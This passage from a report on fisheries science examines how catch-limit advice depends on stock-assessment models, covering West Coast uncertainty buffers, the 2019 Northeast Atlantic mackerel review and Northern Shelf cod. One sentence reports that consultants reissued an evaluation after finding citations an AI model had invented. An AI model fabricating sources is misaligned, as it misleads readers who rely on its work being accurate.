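| Grade | σ | ABC at a risk of 0.45 (tonnes) | ABC at a risk of 0.40 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.25 | 9,690 | 9,390 |
| 1b | 0.5 | 9,390 | 8,810 |
| 1c and 2a | 0.75 | 9,100 | 8,270 |
| 2b | 1.0 | 8,820 | 7,760 |
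| 2c | 1.25 | 8,550 | 7,290 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7,780 | 6,020 |

The middle grades, 1b and 2b, match the defaults of 0.5 and 1.0 that the committee already uses, and Category 3 stays at 2.0. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) makes it possible to check this against real limits for 2027:

| Stock | Overfishing limit (tonnes) | ABC (tonnes) | Ratio | σ implied at a risk of 0.45 |
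|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 14,935 | 13,964 | 0.935 | 0.54 |
| Lingcod (northern) | 4,140 | 3,482 | 0.841 | 1.38 |
| English sole | 4,072 | 3,168 | 0.778 | 2.0 |

The first two values are above the defaults because σ grows as an assessment ages. The published limits fit an annual increase in σ of 7.5 percent of its starting value. At that rate, the buffer for a Category 1 assessment grows from about 6 percent to about 10 percent in ten years.

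Even the largest buffer is small compared with the uncertainty behind it. If σ is 2.0, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true overfishing limit is either less than 14 percent of the estimate or more than seven times as high. Yet the ABC is only 22 percent below the estimate when a council accepts a 45 percent risk of exceeding the true limit, because that risk is close to the 50 percent it would face with no buffer. A buffer also gives little protection when the model is badly biased. For the stock with the new survey vessel in the National Research Council's trial, the Category 3 buffer would have reduced the estimated catch limit from 163 tonnes to 127, still far above the correct 70.

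The choice of risk can affect the ABC more than the grade does. With σ at 0.5, lowering the risk from 0.45 to 0.25 would cut the ABC from 9,390 to about 7,140 tonnes, a bigger cut than moving the assessment from Category 1 to Category 3 would make. The council chooses the risk, but the law gives the committee sole authority over the ABC.

The council has considered the opposite change, raising the maximum risk from 0.45 to 0.499. Staff of the National Marine Fisheries Service (the formal name of NOAA Fisheries) and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) discussed it in a report on ways to make catch limits more flexible. At 0.499, the ABC in the example would be 9,990 tonnes for σ = 0.5 and 9,950 for σ = 2.0, so the grades would remain but have almost no effect on the catch. The staff noted that the committee would first have to confirm that the change didn't call for different values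 of σ.

New England has a cruder default. When scientists can't quantify the uncertainty more precisely, they calculate the ABC from a fishing mortality of 75 percent of FMSY. The white hake limits that the committee was tasked with reconsidering used this rule (Frede 2026). The rule usually reduces the catch by somewhat less than 25 percent, which is similar to the West Coast's Category 3 buffer, but it doesn't reward analysts for a better assessment.

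The West Coast's finer grades should provide such a reward, though they have two weaknesses. The assessment team proposes its own grade, which a subcommittee of the Scientific and Statistical Committee then reviews. The grading table also mixes uncertainty with bad news. Signs of high productivity in the ecosystem count toward a lower σ, and signs of low productivity toward a higher one. But low productivity suggests the estimate is too high, and scientists can be quite certain that productivity is low. Lowering the estimate directly would be clearer.

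### Where σ comes from

A model's own error estimate assumes that its structure is right, so the council needed another source for σ. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, looked at how much the answer had changed when scientists assessed the same stock again. They collected 81 full assessments of 17 West Coast stocks and left out updates, which can't change much by design. Then they followed three steps:

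1. For each stock and year, take the logarithms of all the biomass estimates and average them.
2. Calculate how far each estimate is from that average.
3. Pool these deviations over all the stocks and take their standard deviation.

For example, if one assessment estimates the biomass in 2000 at 80 tonnes and a later one estimates it at 125, their average on the log scale corresponds to 100 tonnes, and the deviations from it are −0.22 and +0.22. Up to 20 years of estimates per stock gave a σ of 0.36. That σ and an accepted risk of 0.40 give a 9 percent reduction.

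On average, the models' own error estimates were about half as large as the variation between assessments. The contrast was greatest for shortspine thornyhead, a long-lived deepwater fish. The error estimate from its latest model was 9 percent, tied for the lowest of all 17 stocks, but its successive assessments varied the most, with a σ of 0.92. A new assessment in 2023 again produced a much lower overfishing limit, and by 2025 the catch limit was 68 percent below its 2020 level, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council.

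Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound. They left out errors in the forecast and in FMSY, and repeated assessments share most of their data. More fundamentally, the method measures how much assessments differ from one another, which can be much less than their actual error. If every assessment of a stock used a natural mortality (M) of 0.2 and the true value was 0.4, the shared error would add nothing to σ.

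The values for the other categories had a weaker basis. The council doubled 0.36 to get 0.72 for Category 2 and quadrupled it to get 1.44 for Category 3. It seems right that less data should mean a larger buffer, but nobody had measured how much larger.

A successor study, *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), compared forecasts of the overfishing limit instead of past biomass estimates. This comparison is closer to what managers need because it also captures forecast errors. The council then adopted larger values of σ and the annual increase (National Marine Fisheries Service, 2019), and the annual increase first affected limits in 2021.

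In September 2025, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's industry advisers objected to a revised formula under which σ would grow faster for stocks with a natural mortality above 0.15. In their *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), they called it a "behind-the-scenes change" that the council's rules didn't clearly describe. A reasonable argument for such a formula is that forecasts go out of date sooner when fish die and are replaced quickly. The limits published in 2026 for bocaccio, one of the stocks in dispute, still fit the original schedule.

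Participants in the evaluation by Remington and colleagues also wanted plainer explanations of when and where buffers apply. The consultants had to reissue that report in May 2026 after finding citations that an AI model had invented, but the participants' complaint is consistent with the advisers' objections.

However, buffers aren't the main reason for low catches. In 2024, boats caught less than a quarter of the limit for 19 of the 42 West Coast stocks and stock groups. A larger buffer has little effect on fishers in such cases, unless the stock swims with others whose limits are tighter.

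### When a panel rejects the model

In late 2016, a panel rejected the model for witch flounder, a flatfish off New England, largely because of its retrospective pattern. Scientists replaced the model with a biomass estimate taken directly from survey tows, and multiplied it by the share of the biomass that boats had caught in earlier years. The acceptable biological catch (ABC) rose from 460 tonnes in 2016 to 878 tonnes in 2017. NOAA Fisheries continued to list the stock as overfished because of other evidence, but could no longer determine whether overfishing was taking place.

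A rejection can raise the catch limit even though scientists now know less about the stock. The higher limit may still be right, because the rejected model may have been too pessimistic. But making the limit more cautious after a rejection would require a separate buffer, which the substitute method doesn't automatically provide.

American and Canadian scientists had given up their model of Georges Bank yellowtail flounder two years earlier, because new data repeatedly showed that its previous biomass estimates were too high. Instead, they averaged three surveys, converted the result to a biomass, and multiplied that by an exploitation rate. Without a model, they had no good way to determine what rate the stock could sustain, so they offered a range of 2 to 16 percent. For a biomass of 2,000 tonnes, this means a catch of 40 to 320 tonnes. With the model rejected, managers had to choose a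 rate themselves despite much of the scientific uncertainty being unresolved.

Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2023) tested substitutes of this kind in *Data rich but model resistant*. They simulated stocks in which unreported catches or rising natural mortality gave an age-based model a strong retrospective pattern. They then set each year's catch using one of 12 simpler methods, a combination of several of them, or the age-based model with a correction for its retrospective pattern. Each catch affected the simulated stock in later years.

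The correction divides the biomass estimate by 1 plus Mohn's rho, so an estimate of 1,000 tonnes with a rho of 0.5 becomes 667 tonnes. No method performed best in every scenario. Several of the simpler methods led to frequent and severe overfishing, and the corrected age-based model did better than several of them.

These simulations undermine the assumption that a simple method avoids the problems of the model it replaces, though they included only two causes of error and so don't show that the New England panels were wrong. If boats hide part of their catch, for instance, a method that relies on reported catches has the same gap in its data. A panel considering a rejection should therefore compare the flawed model with its likely substitute, which is difficult if nobody has prepared the substitute. Under NOAA's procedure, an alternative method should get its own peer review, but analysts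 don't have to prepare the alternative before the panel meets.

### The Faroese fallback

The 2022 review of Faroese cod, haddock and saithe avoided this problem by preparing a simpler category 3 method for each stock. ICES would base its catch advice on that method if the repaired model failed the review's numerical tests.

Suppose a model passes the review, but the next year's rerun gives a Mohn's rho of 0.35, with two of the earlier estimates above the newest assessment's 95 percent confidence interval. With the fallback, the scientists only have to check two numbers, instead of choosing between using a model they distrust and inventing a replacement a few weeks before the advice is due.

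The arrangement also made the models easier to approve, since reviewers could accept a repair that had helped without being sure it would last. Its main drawback is the work of preparing three assessments that might never be used. A fallback can also go out of date, so scientists need to keep its data current while the main model is working.

### An upgrade without a catch figure

Verdicts can also upgrade a stock. *Benchmark workshop on horse mackerel and boarfish (WKBHMB)* (Bleijenberg, Brazier and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2024 benchmark raised North Sea horse mackerel from category 3 to category 1. Scientists had revised the catch data, added catch rates from commercial trawlers and used maturity information from the neighboring western stock. This gave them enough data to fit a full age-based model.

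Despite the upgrade, the workshop decided not to present any catch options because the reference points were too uncertain, though it did set up a forecast method. In a 200-year projection, the stock didn't reach the estimated Blim until about 2060, which made the participants doubt whether that value was appropriate. They were still confident that the stock was in poor condition, since it was far from every reference point they had considered.

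The panel had, in effect, accepted the model for judging the stock's condition but not for recommending a catch. This was reasonable because a forecast can show how many fish will be left after a given catch, but judging whether that is enough requires a reference point.

The upgrade also left open how much the mixing of North Sea and western horse mackerel in the English Channel affects the assessment, because the workshop ran out of time to test it. A category 1 stock has a full model, but the category is little indication of how accurate that model is.

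On the West Coast, an upgrade has a more predictable effect. After assessments in 2021, two stocks in the southern shelf rockfish group moved from Category 3 to Category 2, and the gap between the group's overfishing limit and its catch limit shrank. For a stock whose overfishing limit stayed at 10,000 tonnes, the same upgrade would add about 1,040 tonnes to the acceptable biological catch (ABC) if managers accepted a 0.45 probability of overfishing.

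### Why reference points change with the model

The horse mackerel case shows that a model without suitable reference points can't produce catch advice. Using a new model with old reference points can be worse, because it produces wrong advice.

Suppose the old model estimates a stock at 900 tonnes and its Blim, the lowest biomass in its history, at 600. A new model halves every estimate, past and present, so the stock is now estimated at 450 tonnes and Blim at 300. In both models, the stock is 50 percent above Blim. But if managers compare the new estimate of 450 with the old Blim of 600, the stock appears to be below Blim, and they might close the fishery only because the scale of the estimates changed.

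Fishing mortality has the same problem. If a benchmark raises natural mortality (M) from 0.2 to 0.4, the model estimates more fish and usually a more productive stock, so FMSY changes too. Keeping the old FMSY would combine the new model's estimate of stock size with the old model's estimate of how fast the stock replaces itself.

Uncertainty in the model also feeds into the reference points. ICES often calculates a precautionary biomass, Bpa, as

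Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645·σ)

where σ is now the uncertainty in the model's estimate of spawning stock biomass. With Blim at 300 tonnes, Bpa is 417 tonnes if σ is 0.2 and 491 if it is 0.3. ICES often uses Bpa as MSY Btrigger, so a less certain model can lead to lower catches at the same estimated biomass. The 2024 benchmark derived Bpa for western horse mackerel from the model's uncertainty in this way. ICES also limits FMSY so that fishing at that rate carries no more than a 5 percent risk of the stock falling below Blim. Some of the precaution that the West Coast applies after calculating the overfishing limit is therefore already in the ICES reference points.

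West Coast managers set the target as a fixed percentage of the biomass that a stock would have without fishing, 40 percent for rockfish and 25 percent for flatfish. Each new model gives a new estimate of the unfished biomass, and managers recalculate the target in tonnes from it. This leaves less room for argument than choosing a new Blim from the stock's history.

A 2022 workshop considered moving ICES closer to that approach. One proposal would have set Blim at a fraction of unfished biomass for about two-thirds of category 1 stocks. ICES (2024) reports that the participants couldn't agree on it, partly because small stocks may reproduce even less well than scientists had assumed.

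When the reference points are reset, a stock's official status can improve solely because Blim went down. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the new biomass against the new reference points, the old biomass against the old ones, and an explanation of any difference in status.

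## What happens between reviews

Between benchmarks, the assessment team reruns the accepted model with new data, usually every year, and may correct errors and make small technical changes. If a problem with the model emerges before its next benchmark is due, ICES can review part of the model early, in what it has often called an "inter-benchmark".

The catch advice can change a lot between reviews even if the method stays the same, because new data also alter the estimates for past years. In 2024, for example, scientists expected Greenland halibut in the Barents Sea to fall below Bpa, the precautionary biomass, within the year. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026) report in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* that the estimates have since risen and that the stock is above Bpa. The advised catch rose from 14,891 tonnes for 2026 to 19,610 tonnes for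 2027.

The team also has to make new choices for each forecast. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), two- and three-year-olds would make up more than 40 percent of the spawning stock in 2027, and the scientists had to assume how many there would be. They based that number on the years 2017 to 2025 to reflect the stock's recent low productivity. The same model would probably have given a different catch if they had used a longer period.

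Data sources can also shrink or disappear. The mackerel model uses a survey of fish eggs, but Norway has announced that it won't take part, according to PelAC's *Pelagic Advisory Council Advice on the Benchmark report on Northeast Atlantic Mackerel* (2025). PelAC is a council of stakeholders that advises the European Commission on stocks such as mackerel and herring.

Such problems tend to build up until the results look wrong. PelAC (2026) quotes a benchmark report on horse mackerel that called the ICES process "reactive to the degrading quality of the update assessments rather than proactive".

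### The request to reopen the mackerel model

In September 2018, ICES advised catching no more than 318,403 tonnes of Northeast Atlantic mackerel in 2019. This was 68 percent below the combined quotas of 998,000 tonnes that the fishing countries had declared for 2018.

The European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands, which shared the stock under an agreement, met five times that autumn. Ireland's fisheries minister said in a written answer (Oireachtas, 2019) that they agreed on a 20 percent cut and asked ICES to review the model, especially its use of tagging data. Their limit for 2019 was about 650,000 tonnes, roughly twice the advised catch.

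The states had an obvious interest in a higher figure, but the 2018 advice had already warned that the result was sensitive to some of the data. Nielsen, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Interbenchmark Workshop on the assessment of northeast Atlantic mackerel (IBPNEAMac)*, report that when the expert group left out the tagging data, the estimated stock changed substantially, and the group felt poorly prepared to explain why.

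The review was much quicker than a full benchmark. It began with a three-day meeting in December 2018, continued with two online meetings and ended with a four-day meeting in March 2019.

### How the tags pulled the estimate down

Since 2011, scientists have injected mackerel with small radio-frequency tags and released them, mainly off Ireland. Scanners in fish factories detect the tags when boats land the fish. The basic calculation is

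fish in the sea = tagged fish still at large × fish scanned / tags found

Suppose scientists release 20,000 tagged fish, and the factories later scan 10 million fish and find 100 tags. If 40 percent of the tagged fish survived and kept a working tag, 8,000 were still at large and the stock has 800 million fish. If only 10 percent did, it has 200 million. (This leaves out deaths that affect tagged and untagged fish equally.)

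The two percentages are close to the mackerel model's estimates of about 40 percent for an older program with steel tags and about 10 percent for the radio tags. This share is labeled "survival" in the model, but it also reflects lost tags, scanning errors and anything else that reduces the number of tags found. Because the model has to estimate this share, the tags are better evidence of the trend in the stock than of its size.

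The trend was misleading too. Estimates from tags that had spent many years at sea were consistently higher than estimates from tags found soon after release. One possible reason is that fish lose their tags over time, so that fewer turn up and the stock looks larger. In an exploratory run, Nielsen and colleagues estimated the loss at a rate of 0.13 a year. If the estimate from tags found after one year is 100, this rate gives the following estimates for a stock that never changes:

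| Years between release and recapture | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 114 |
| 3 | 130 |
| 4 | 148 |
| 5 | 168 |
| 6 | 192 |

By 2017, fish from the 2011 release had been turning up for six years, and the simple average of the six estimates is 142. Fish from the 2016 release had been turning up for only one year, and the single estimate is 100. The data would therefore show a false decline of 30 percent.

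The tags also had more influence every year. The model treated each combination of age, release year and recapture year as a separate observation. Old tags kept turning up alongside new ones, so every year added more observations than the one before. By 2018 there were 208, and the tags affected the recent estimates much more than any survey did, although the group rated the consistency of the tag data as moderate to poor. The method had not changed since a benchmark accepted it in 2017, but the accumulating data had shifted the balance between the sources.

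The group couldn't establish that mackerel really lose their tags. The newest recaptures didn't fit the pattern, and it was no longer visible when the scientists looked at each fishing area separately. It could also have come from tagged fish not mixing fully with the rest of the stock, or from the growing number of factories with scanners. So instead of building tag loss into the model, the group discarded the data it trusted least. It kept only fish that

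- scientists had released in 2013 or later,
- were at least five years old at release, and
- turned up within two years.

This left 49 observations. The estimate of the 2018 spawning stock rose from just above 2 million tonnes to just under 4 million, and the estimated start of the stock's decline moved from 2011 to around 2015.

### A setting left over from old software

The group also corrected a setting that had little to do with the tags. When a benchmark first approved this type of model for mackerel in 2014, the software couldn't find a solution unless the analysts simplified the model. One simplification treated the catch figures as equally reliable for fish of all ages, even though the figures for fish under two were poor. Boats discarded most of these fish, and only some countries estimated how many.

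By the 2017 benchmark, better software had made it unnecessary to assume that the catch figures were equally reliable for fish of all ages, but the scientists ran out of time to remove the assumption. They had adopted it to suit a computer program, and it helped determine the advice for several years. The 2019 review let the reliability vary with age. The model then fitted the catches of older fish more closely and the surveys and tags less closely.

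As a result, catch data dominated the assessment. Nielsen and colleagues thought this might seem regrettable, but attributed it to weaknesses in the other data sources. Six years later, the next benchmark still listed the model's overfitting to catch data as a problem to investigate.

### Twice the fish, more than twice the catch

On 15 May 2019, ICES raised its catch advice for that year from 318,403 tonnes to 770,358, an increase of 142 percent. The advised catch rose by more than the biomass estimate because the advice rule reduces fishing mortality when a stock is below MSY Btrigger, in proportion to the shortfall. The old estimate was below the trigger and the new one was well above it, so the reduction no longer applied. The review had also raised FMSY from 0.21 to 0.23.

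ICES published the new figure in *Norway special request for revised 2019 advice on mackerel (Scomber scombrus)* (2019). A government can therefore ask for new advice as well as for a review of the model. In this case, the new advice did not change the agreed limit. The three parties met twice more in May and June but couldn't agree on an increase.

Such revisions had become common for mackerel. ICES's *Creating a research roadmap for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019) counted five times in six years that the advice changed during the year it applied to. Paul Fernandes of the University of Aberdeen found it unacceptable that an assessment of such a valuable fish "doubles with a mere tweak of one source of data". He blamed a lack of investment in the science.

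### Can a convenient request be trusted?

The three external reviewers came from Canada, the United States and the Atlantic tuna commission. They accepted the new model as the best available, found no flaws in its mathematics and saw no strong political agendas among the participants. But they described the removal of the early releases and late recaptures as a "pragmatic short-term solution", and wanted experiments in which scientists put two tags in each fish to measure how many tags get lost.

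The reviewers were less happy with the process. Nobody had clearly defined their role, and they didn't receive an organized set of documents. They also couldn't review several items in the terms of reference, including an updated index of young fish, because the group had dealt with those at the December meeting and didn't present them again in March. The missing index was a significant gap because the model relied almost entirely on it to estimate the youngest fish once it no longer had to follow the poor catch figures for them.

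Seven of the 30 listed participants worked for fishing companies or their associations. One, a scientist from the Danish pelagic producers' organization, was among the two people assigned to work on the reference points, and several others contributed analyses. Industry scientists may have been the best people for some of this work, but their employers stood to gain from the result.

Jens Christian Holst, a Norwegian participant, argued in a minority statement that the new model still badly underestimated the stock. Experiments had found that fish survived equally well under the two tagging methods, so he wanted the model to use one survival rate for both. This would have made the estimated spawning stock about 2.5 times as large. The rest of the group resisted the change, replying that the rate covers more than survival. For example, fish may lose tags from the abdomen when they spawn, and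 scientists had put all the radio tags there for food safety but many of the steel tags into muscle. A run with a single rate also fitted the data badly and had a strong retrospective pattern.

There is fairly good evidence that the 2019 correction was honest. Scientists had found the fault before the governments asked, the group could explain it, and the group turned down an even more convenient estimate. The choice of data was less convincing. One stated reason for the two-year cutoff was to reduce the influence of the tags, and the participants could see how each option changed the stock estimate. SEDAR's data panels, by contrast, must ignore how their choices would affect the catch.

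A more serious problem is which models get an early review. Suppose a model is equally likely to estimate a stock of 100 tonnes at 70 or at 130. Governments ask for a review whenever the estimate is low, and the review always finds the right answer. The estimates managers use are then either 100 or 130, with an average of 115. The process overestimates the stock by 15 percent on average, even though every review is honest, because nobody asks for a review of the high estimates.

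Governments can keep the right to request a review, since they may notice real faults. A better solution than removing that right is to set criteria that trigger a review whether a model's estimates are too high or too low, as the 2022 review of the Faroese stocks did when it specified how each model could fail.

### Mackerel after the early review

The advice went up again for 2020 and then declined every year until 2026:

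| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2019 | 318,403, later 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (expected) |
| 2026 | 174,357 | – | about 400,000 (expected) |
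| 2027 | 352,938 | – | – |

ICES's table of past advice gives only the revised figure for 2019. Boats caught 9 percent more than that figure, but 163 percent more than the advice in force when the year began. Anyone who uses such tables to judge how well governments follow scientific advice should check for revisions.

The early review didn't make the model stable. By December 2024, according to PelAC, estimates for past years had changed by as much as 2 million tonnes between assessments, and the model fitted the egg survey poorly. A full benchmark followed in March 2025 and reversed or replaced several of the decisions made in 2019:

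- **Tags:** The model now uses the tag data as an index of abundance, like a survey. The 2019 group had considered this option and rejected it.
- **Young fish:** The model starts at age two. In 2019 it started at age zero, although the group warned that those estimates were unreliable and the reviewers suggested using three-year-olds for the reference points.
- **Natural mortality (M):** The rate now varies with age. It had been 0.15 for all fish.

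The last change had the largest effect. Bartolino, Bjarnason and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)*, report that the estimated spawning stock rose by 60 percent and fishing mortality fell by 26 percent, mostly because of the revised natural mortality (M). Holst had asked for work on M in 2019, although he suspected that it had risen over time, not that it varied with age. The group answered that the subject was outside its terms of reference and that nobody had brought an analysis. The external reviewers also noted that M received less attention than the tags. Narrow terms of reference made the early review fast, but they also focused three months of work on the fault that had caused the complaint and left a larger question open for six years.

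The 2025 benchmark did support one conclusion of the early review. The stock still appears to have peaked around 2014, several years later than the 2018 assessment had indicated. However, the two models share most of their data, so this is only weak confirmation.

The benchmark also reset the reference points. MSY Btrigger rose by 60 percent, the same as the biomass estimate, and FMSY fell by 27 percent, almost the same as the fishing mortality estimate. Relative to the new reference points, the stock was in about the same condition as before.

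### From a 70 percent cut to a 102 percent increase

A few months after the benchmark had raised the estimated stock by 60 percent, ICES cut the advised catch by 70 percent, from 576,958 tonnes for 2025 to 174,357 for 2026. It gave three reasons: the stock was declining, the benchmark had changed the view of it, and the spawning stock was below Blim. When the spawning stock is below Blim, ICES looks for a catch that gives it a 50 percent chance of being above Blim again by 2027. The usual rule for a stock below MSY Btrigger would have given 299,010 tonnes, so the stricter rule accounts for nearly a third of the cut.

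A year later the spawning stock was just above Blim again, at 3.2 million tonnes against a limit of about 3.07 million. The advised catch for 2027 doubled to 352,938 tonnes. The Norwegian Institute of Marine Research's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) points out that the small difference between the stock and Blim has a large effect on the advice. Even if boats keep to the advised catch, there is a 33 percent risk that the stock will be below Blim in 2028.

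Following the doubled advice would still mean cutting catches by 11 percent, because boats were expected to catch about 400,000 tonnes in 2026, far more than ICES had advised (Lecourrier.vn, *Maquereau*, 2026). Ian Gatt of the Scottish Pelagic Sustainability Group, who also took part in the 2019 review, said the improvement vindicated the governments' decision on the 2026 limit (Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026).

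The previous year's forecast put the 2026 spawning stock at 2.78 million tonnes even if nobody caught any mackerel that year, so the choice of catch limit can't explain an estimate of 3.2 million. Are Salthaug, the Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, credited both the lower catch and a fair number of two-year-olds joining the stock. The young fish, or a revision of the earlier estimates, must account for most of the difference. With the advised catch, the stock would have been larger still in 2027.

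ICES didn't revise its advice for the current year after the 2025 benchmark. Salthaug told Fish Focus (2025) that ICES doesn't usually do so, because a change of method is mainly about the history of the stock. This default is sensible because reissuing the advice after every improvement would give governments a reason to time their requests to suit the quota negotiations.

Governments can also ask about the harvest rule instead of the model. In 2026 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands expected that mackerel might be below safe limits again, and wanted rules that would still allow some fishing while the stock recovered. ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* contains their request, with a preferred deadline of 19 August. They proposed a simplified type of simulation because time was short. Openly asking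 for a more lenient rule seems better than looking for faults in the model, because it makes clear that the choice is about how much risk to accept. However, a rushed simulation is a poor basis for a rule that may last for years.

### An error in the cod forecast

Cod on the Northern Shelf, which includes the North Sea and the waters west of Scotland, belong to at least three populations. Since 2023, ICES has assessed them as the northwestern, southern and Viking substocks. They spawn in separate areas early in the year and mix at other times, when boats catch them together.

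In June 2024, ICES advised a 2025 catch of 19,321 tonnes for Northern Shelf cod. It later cut this by 20 percent, to 15,511 tonnes. FiskerForum's *Downward revision of ICES Northern Shelf Cod advice* attributes the change to an error in the forecasting model, which simulates the future of all the substocks many times with random variation.

ICES could correct the error without a new benchmark, which is appropriate. But the standard tests would probably not have revealed it, because most of them check the assessment model and not the forecast. An error in the forecast can change the catch advice without changing any diagnostic.

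Neither a benchmark nor a stock annex guarantees that the computer code matches the described method. The mackerel group discussed this kind of gap in 2019 and agreed that ICES needed documented quality checks for its assessments. It noted that such checks didn't yet exist for every source of mackerel data.

ICES has since made it easier for outsiders to check the work. Its 2025 mackerel advice, for instance, links to the assessment's code in a public repository. But publishing code only helps if somebody examines it. For a new forecasting program, a benchmark could require a second analyst to reproduce the catch advice independently, or it could test the program on a simple invented stock whose correct answer is easy to calculate by hand. Either check would take far less effort than a second round of quota negotiations.

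### Zero catch and the tiger team

ICES advised catching no cod on the Northern Shelf in 2026 because the southern substock was below Blim and boats can't reliably avoid southern fish when the substocks mix. If managers applied the precautionary rule only to the southern substock, the advice allowed 12,280 tonnes from the other two. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES advises zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026* (2025) reports that even a complete closure might not stop the decline.

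SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea* reports that the Shetland Fishermen's Association called a closure "fleet-ending madness" for boats that were surrounded by cod. The association proposed keeping the 2025 limit for another year, and argued that delays, technical errors and scientific uncertainty had undermined the advice. Correcting the forecast error had lowered the recommended catch, so the error was a poor argument for a higher one, but it did give the industry a reason to doubt the next figure.

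Norway, the EU and the UK kept the fishery open. The 2026 quotas came to 14,035 tonnes, 14 percent above the higher of the two options in the advice. By October, scientists expected the catch to reach 21,131 tonnes, including 3,791 tonnes of discards.

ICES had already begun its year-long review of the cod model. ICES's *Tiger team tackles Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2025) describes the group of specialists who carried it out, led by the American scientist Steven Cadrin. The Advisory Committee opened the review itself because of uncertainty about the substocks and how much they mix. The committee's chair coordinated the selection of members, some of whom came from the expert group that assesses the cod. Their knowledge was useful, but their involvement made the review less independent than one by a panel of outsiders.

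The team was to produce a revised assessment and forecast by August 2026, a deadline later postponed to September. It was also to identify missing data and research priorities for the next full benchmark. The lack of data on mixing was an obvious candidate. In February 2026, ICES (2026) published separate advice on how to collect these data, since no model can estimate where each substock is from data that don't distinguish between substocks.

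Stakeholders could not observe the team's work because ICES rules don't provide for observers at this level of review. Instead, ICES held update meetings for them, including ones in December 2025 and May 2026. In the mackerel review, by contrast, people from the industry had attended in person and helped with the analysis.

Keeping people with a financial interest out of decisions about the model is reasonable, especially while their governments are negotiating quotas, but banning them from watching is harder to justify. A silent observer can't change the model but can confirm that the scientists considered the alternatives, which would have been valuable where the industry already distrusted the advice on the stock. At update meetings, stakeholders see only what the team has chosen to present.

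### The cod advice for 2027

In October 2026, ICES again offered two options: no catch, or up to 8,574 tonnes. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026) gives the details:

| Substock | Condition | Catch under the second option (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern | Below Blim | 0 |
| Northwestern | Below Blim | 3,704 |
| Viking | Between Blim and Bpa | 4,870 |

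The second option is 30 percent lower than the year before. It applies the precautionary rule only to the southern substock, even though the northwestern one is now below Blim too. Bjarte Bogstad, who represents Norway on the matter at ICES, said that any fishing would increase the risk that the two substocks stay below Blim. Cahill (2026) reports in *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters* that 29 scientists urged the UK government to follow the science.

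It is unclear whether this advice came from the tiger team's model. In May, ICES's *Tiger team updates on progress towards addressing Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2026) said the draft 2027 advice would be based on the revised assessment and forecast. The Norwegian institute's summary of the final advice mentions neither the team nor a change of model. If ICES did use the revised version, readers of that summary can't tell how much of the 30 percent reduction came from fewer fish and how much from a different method. ICES was clearer about mackerel in 2025, when it listed the benchmark among the reasons for the cut, though it didn't say how many tonnes each reason accounted for.

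The form of the advice didn't change in either case. A better model may estimate the substocks more accurately, but governments still have to choose between closing a mixed fishery and accepting more risk to its weakest substock.

### The Barents Sea without ICES

Norway and Russia share the large stocks of the Barents Sea, including Northeast Arctic cod. ICES used to assess these stocks, but it suspended all Russian participation on 30 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia announced in December 2024 that it would leave ICES, and did so a year later.

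Scientists from the two countries now assess cod, haddock, beaked redfish, Greenland halibut and capelin in a joint working group. ICES still advises on several other stocks in the area, such as saithe and coastal cod. Howell and colleagues stress that the group's work is not ICES advice but say it follows the methods agreed at ICES benchmarks and the two countries' agreed rules for setting catches.

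An accepted method can outlast the institution that reviewed it, at least for a while. According to Havforskningsinstituttet, the cod advice issued in 2025 used the method from a 2021 benchmark. Both countries know the method and have the data, and neither has to accept a model the other invented. For two governments with very poor relations, this is probably the main advantage of keeping it.

The method has already begun to change. In 2024 the scientists revised the model that predicts how many young cod will join the stock. In 2026 they changed the assessment itself, so that it treats the uncertainty of large and small catches differently. This change improved the fit, slightly reduced the retrospective pattern and slightly raised the estimated stock. The group already used the same approach for haddock, and ICES now uses it for saithe.

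At ICES, the Advisory Committee could have decided whether such a change needed outside reviewers. Howell and colleagues don't say in their summary who reviewed this one, if anyone did. The research director of Russia's fisheries institute is listed both as an author of the report and as one of the people who approved it. Each revision may be small and sensible, but after several the benchmark no longer covers the model in use, and the two countries have no neutral body to tell them when that happens.

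The advised catch of cod rose from 269,440 tonnes for 2026 to 312,667 for 2027. Most of the increase came from the agreed catch rule, which accounts for the stock's expected growth. Based only on the stock's current condition, the advice would have been 272,528 tonnes. Howell and colleagues warn that few young cod will follow the ones now entering the fishery, and that quotas above the advice could reverse the small recovery they expect. The two countries set the cod quota above the advice in both 2025 and 2026.

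Beaked redfish will be a harder test of the arrangement, because its model is undergoing a full benchmark revision. The current model is quite uncertain, mainly because the surveys don't cover the stock consistently and there are few data on the ages of the fish. There is also no accepted FMSY. The group has therefore given advice for one year instead of the usual two. It advises a catch of 67,090 tonnes for 2027, which keeps fishing mortality at its present level. Howell and colleagues expect the benchmark could change the advice significantly. If it does, one or both countries will have to accept a very different quota based on a model that ICES has not reviewed.

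## How well the reviews work

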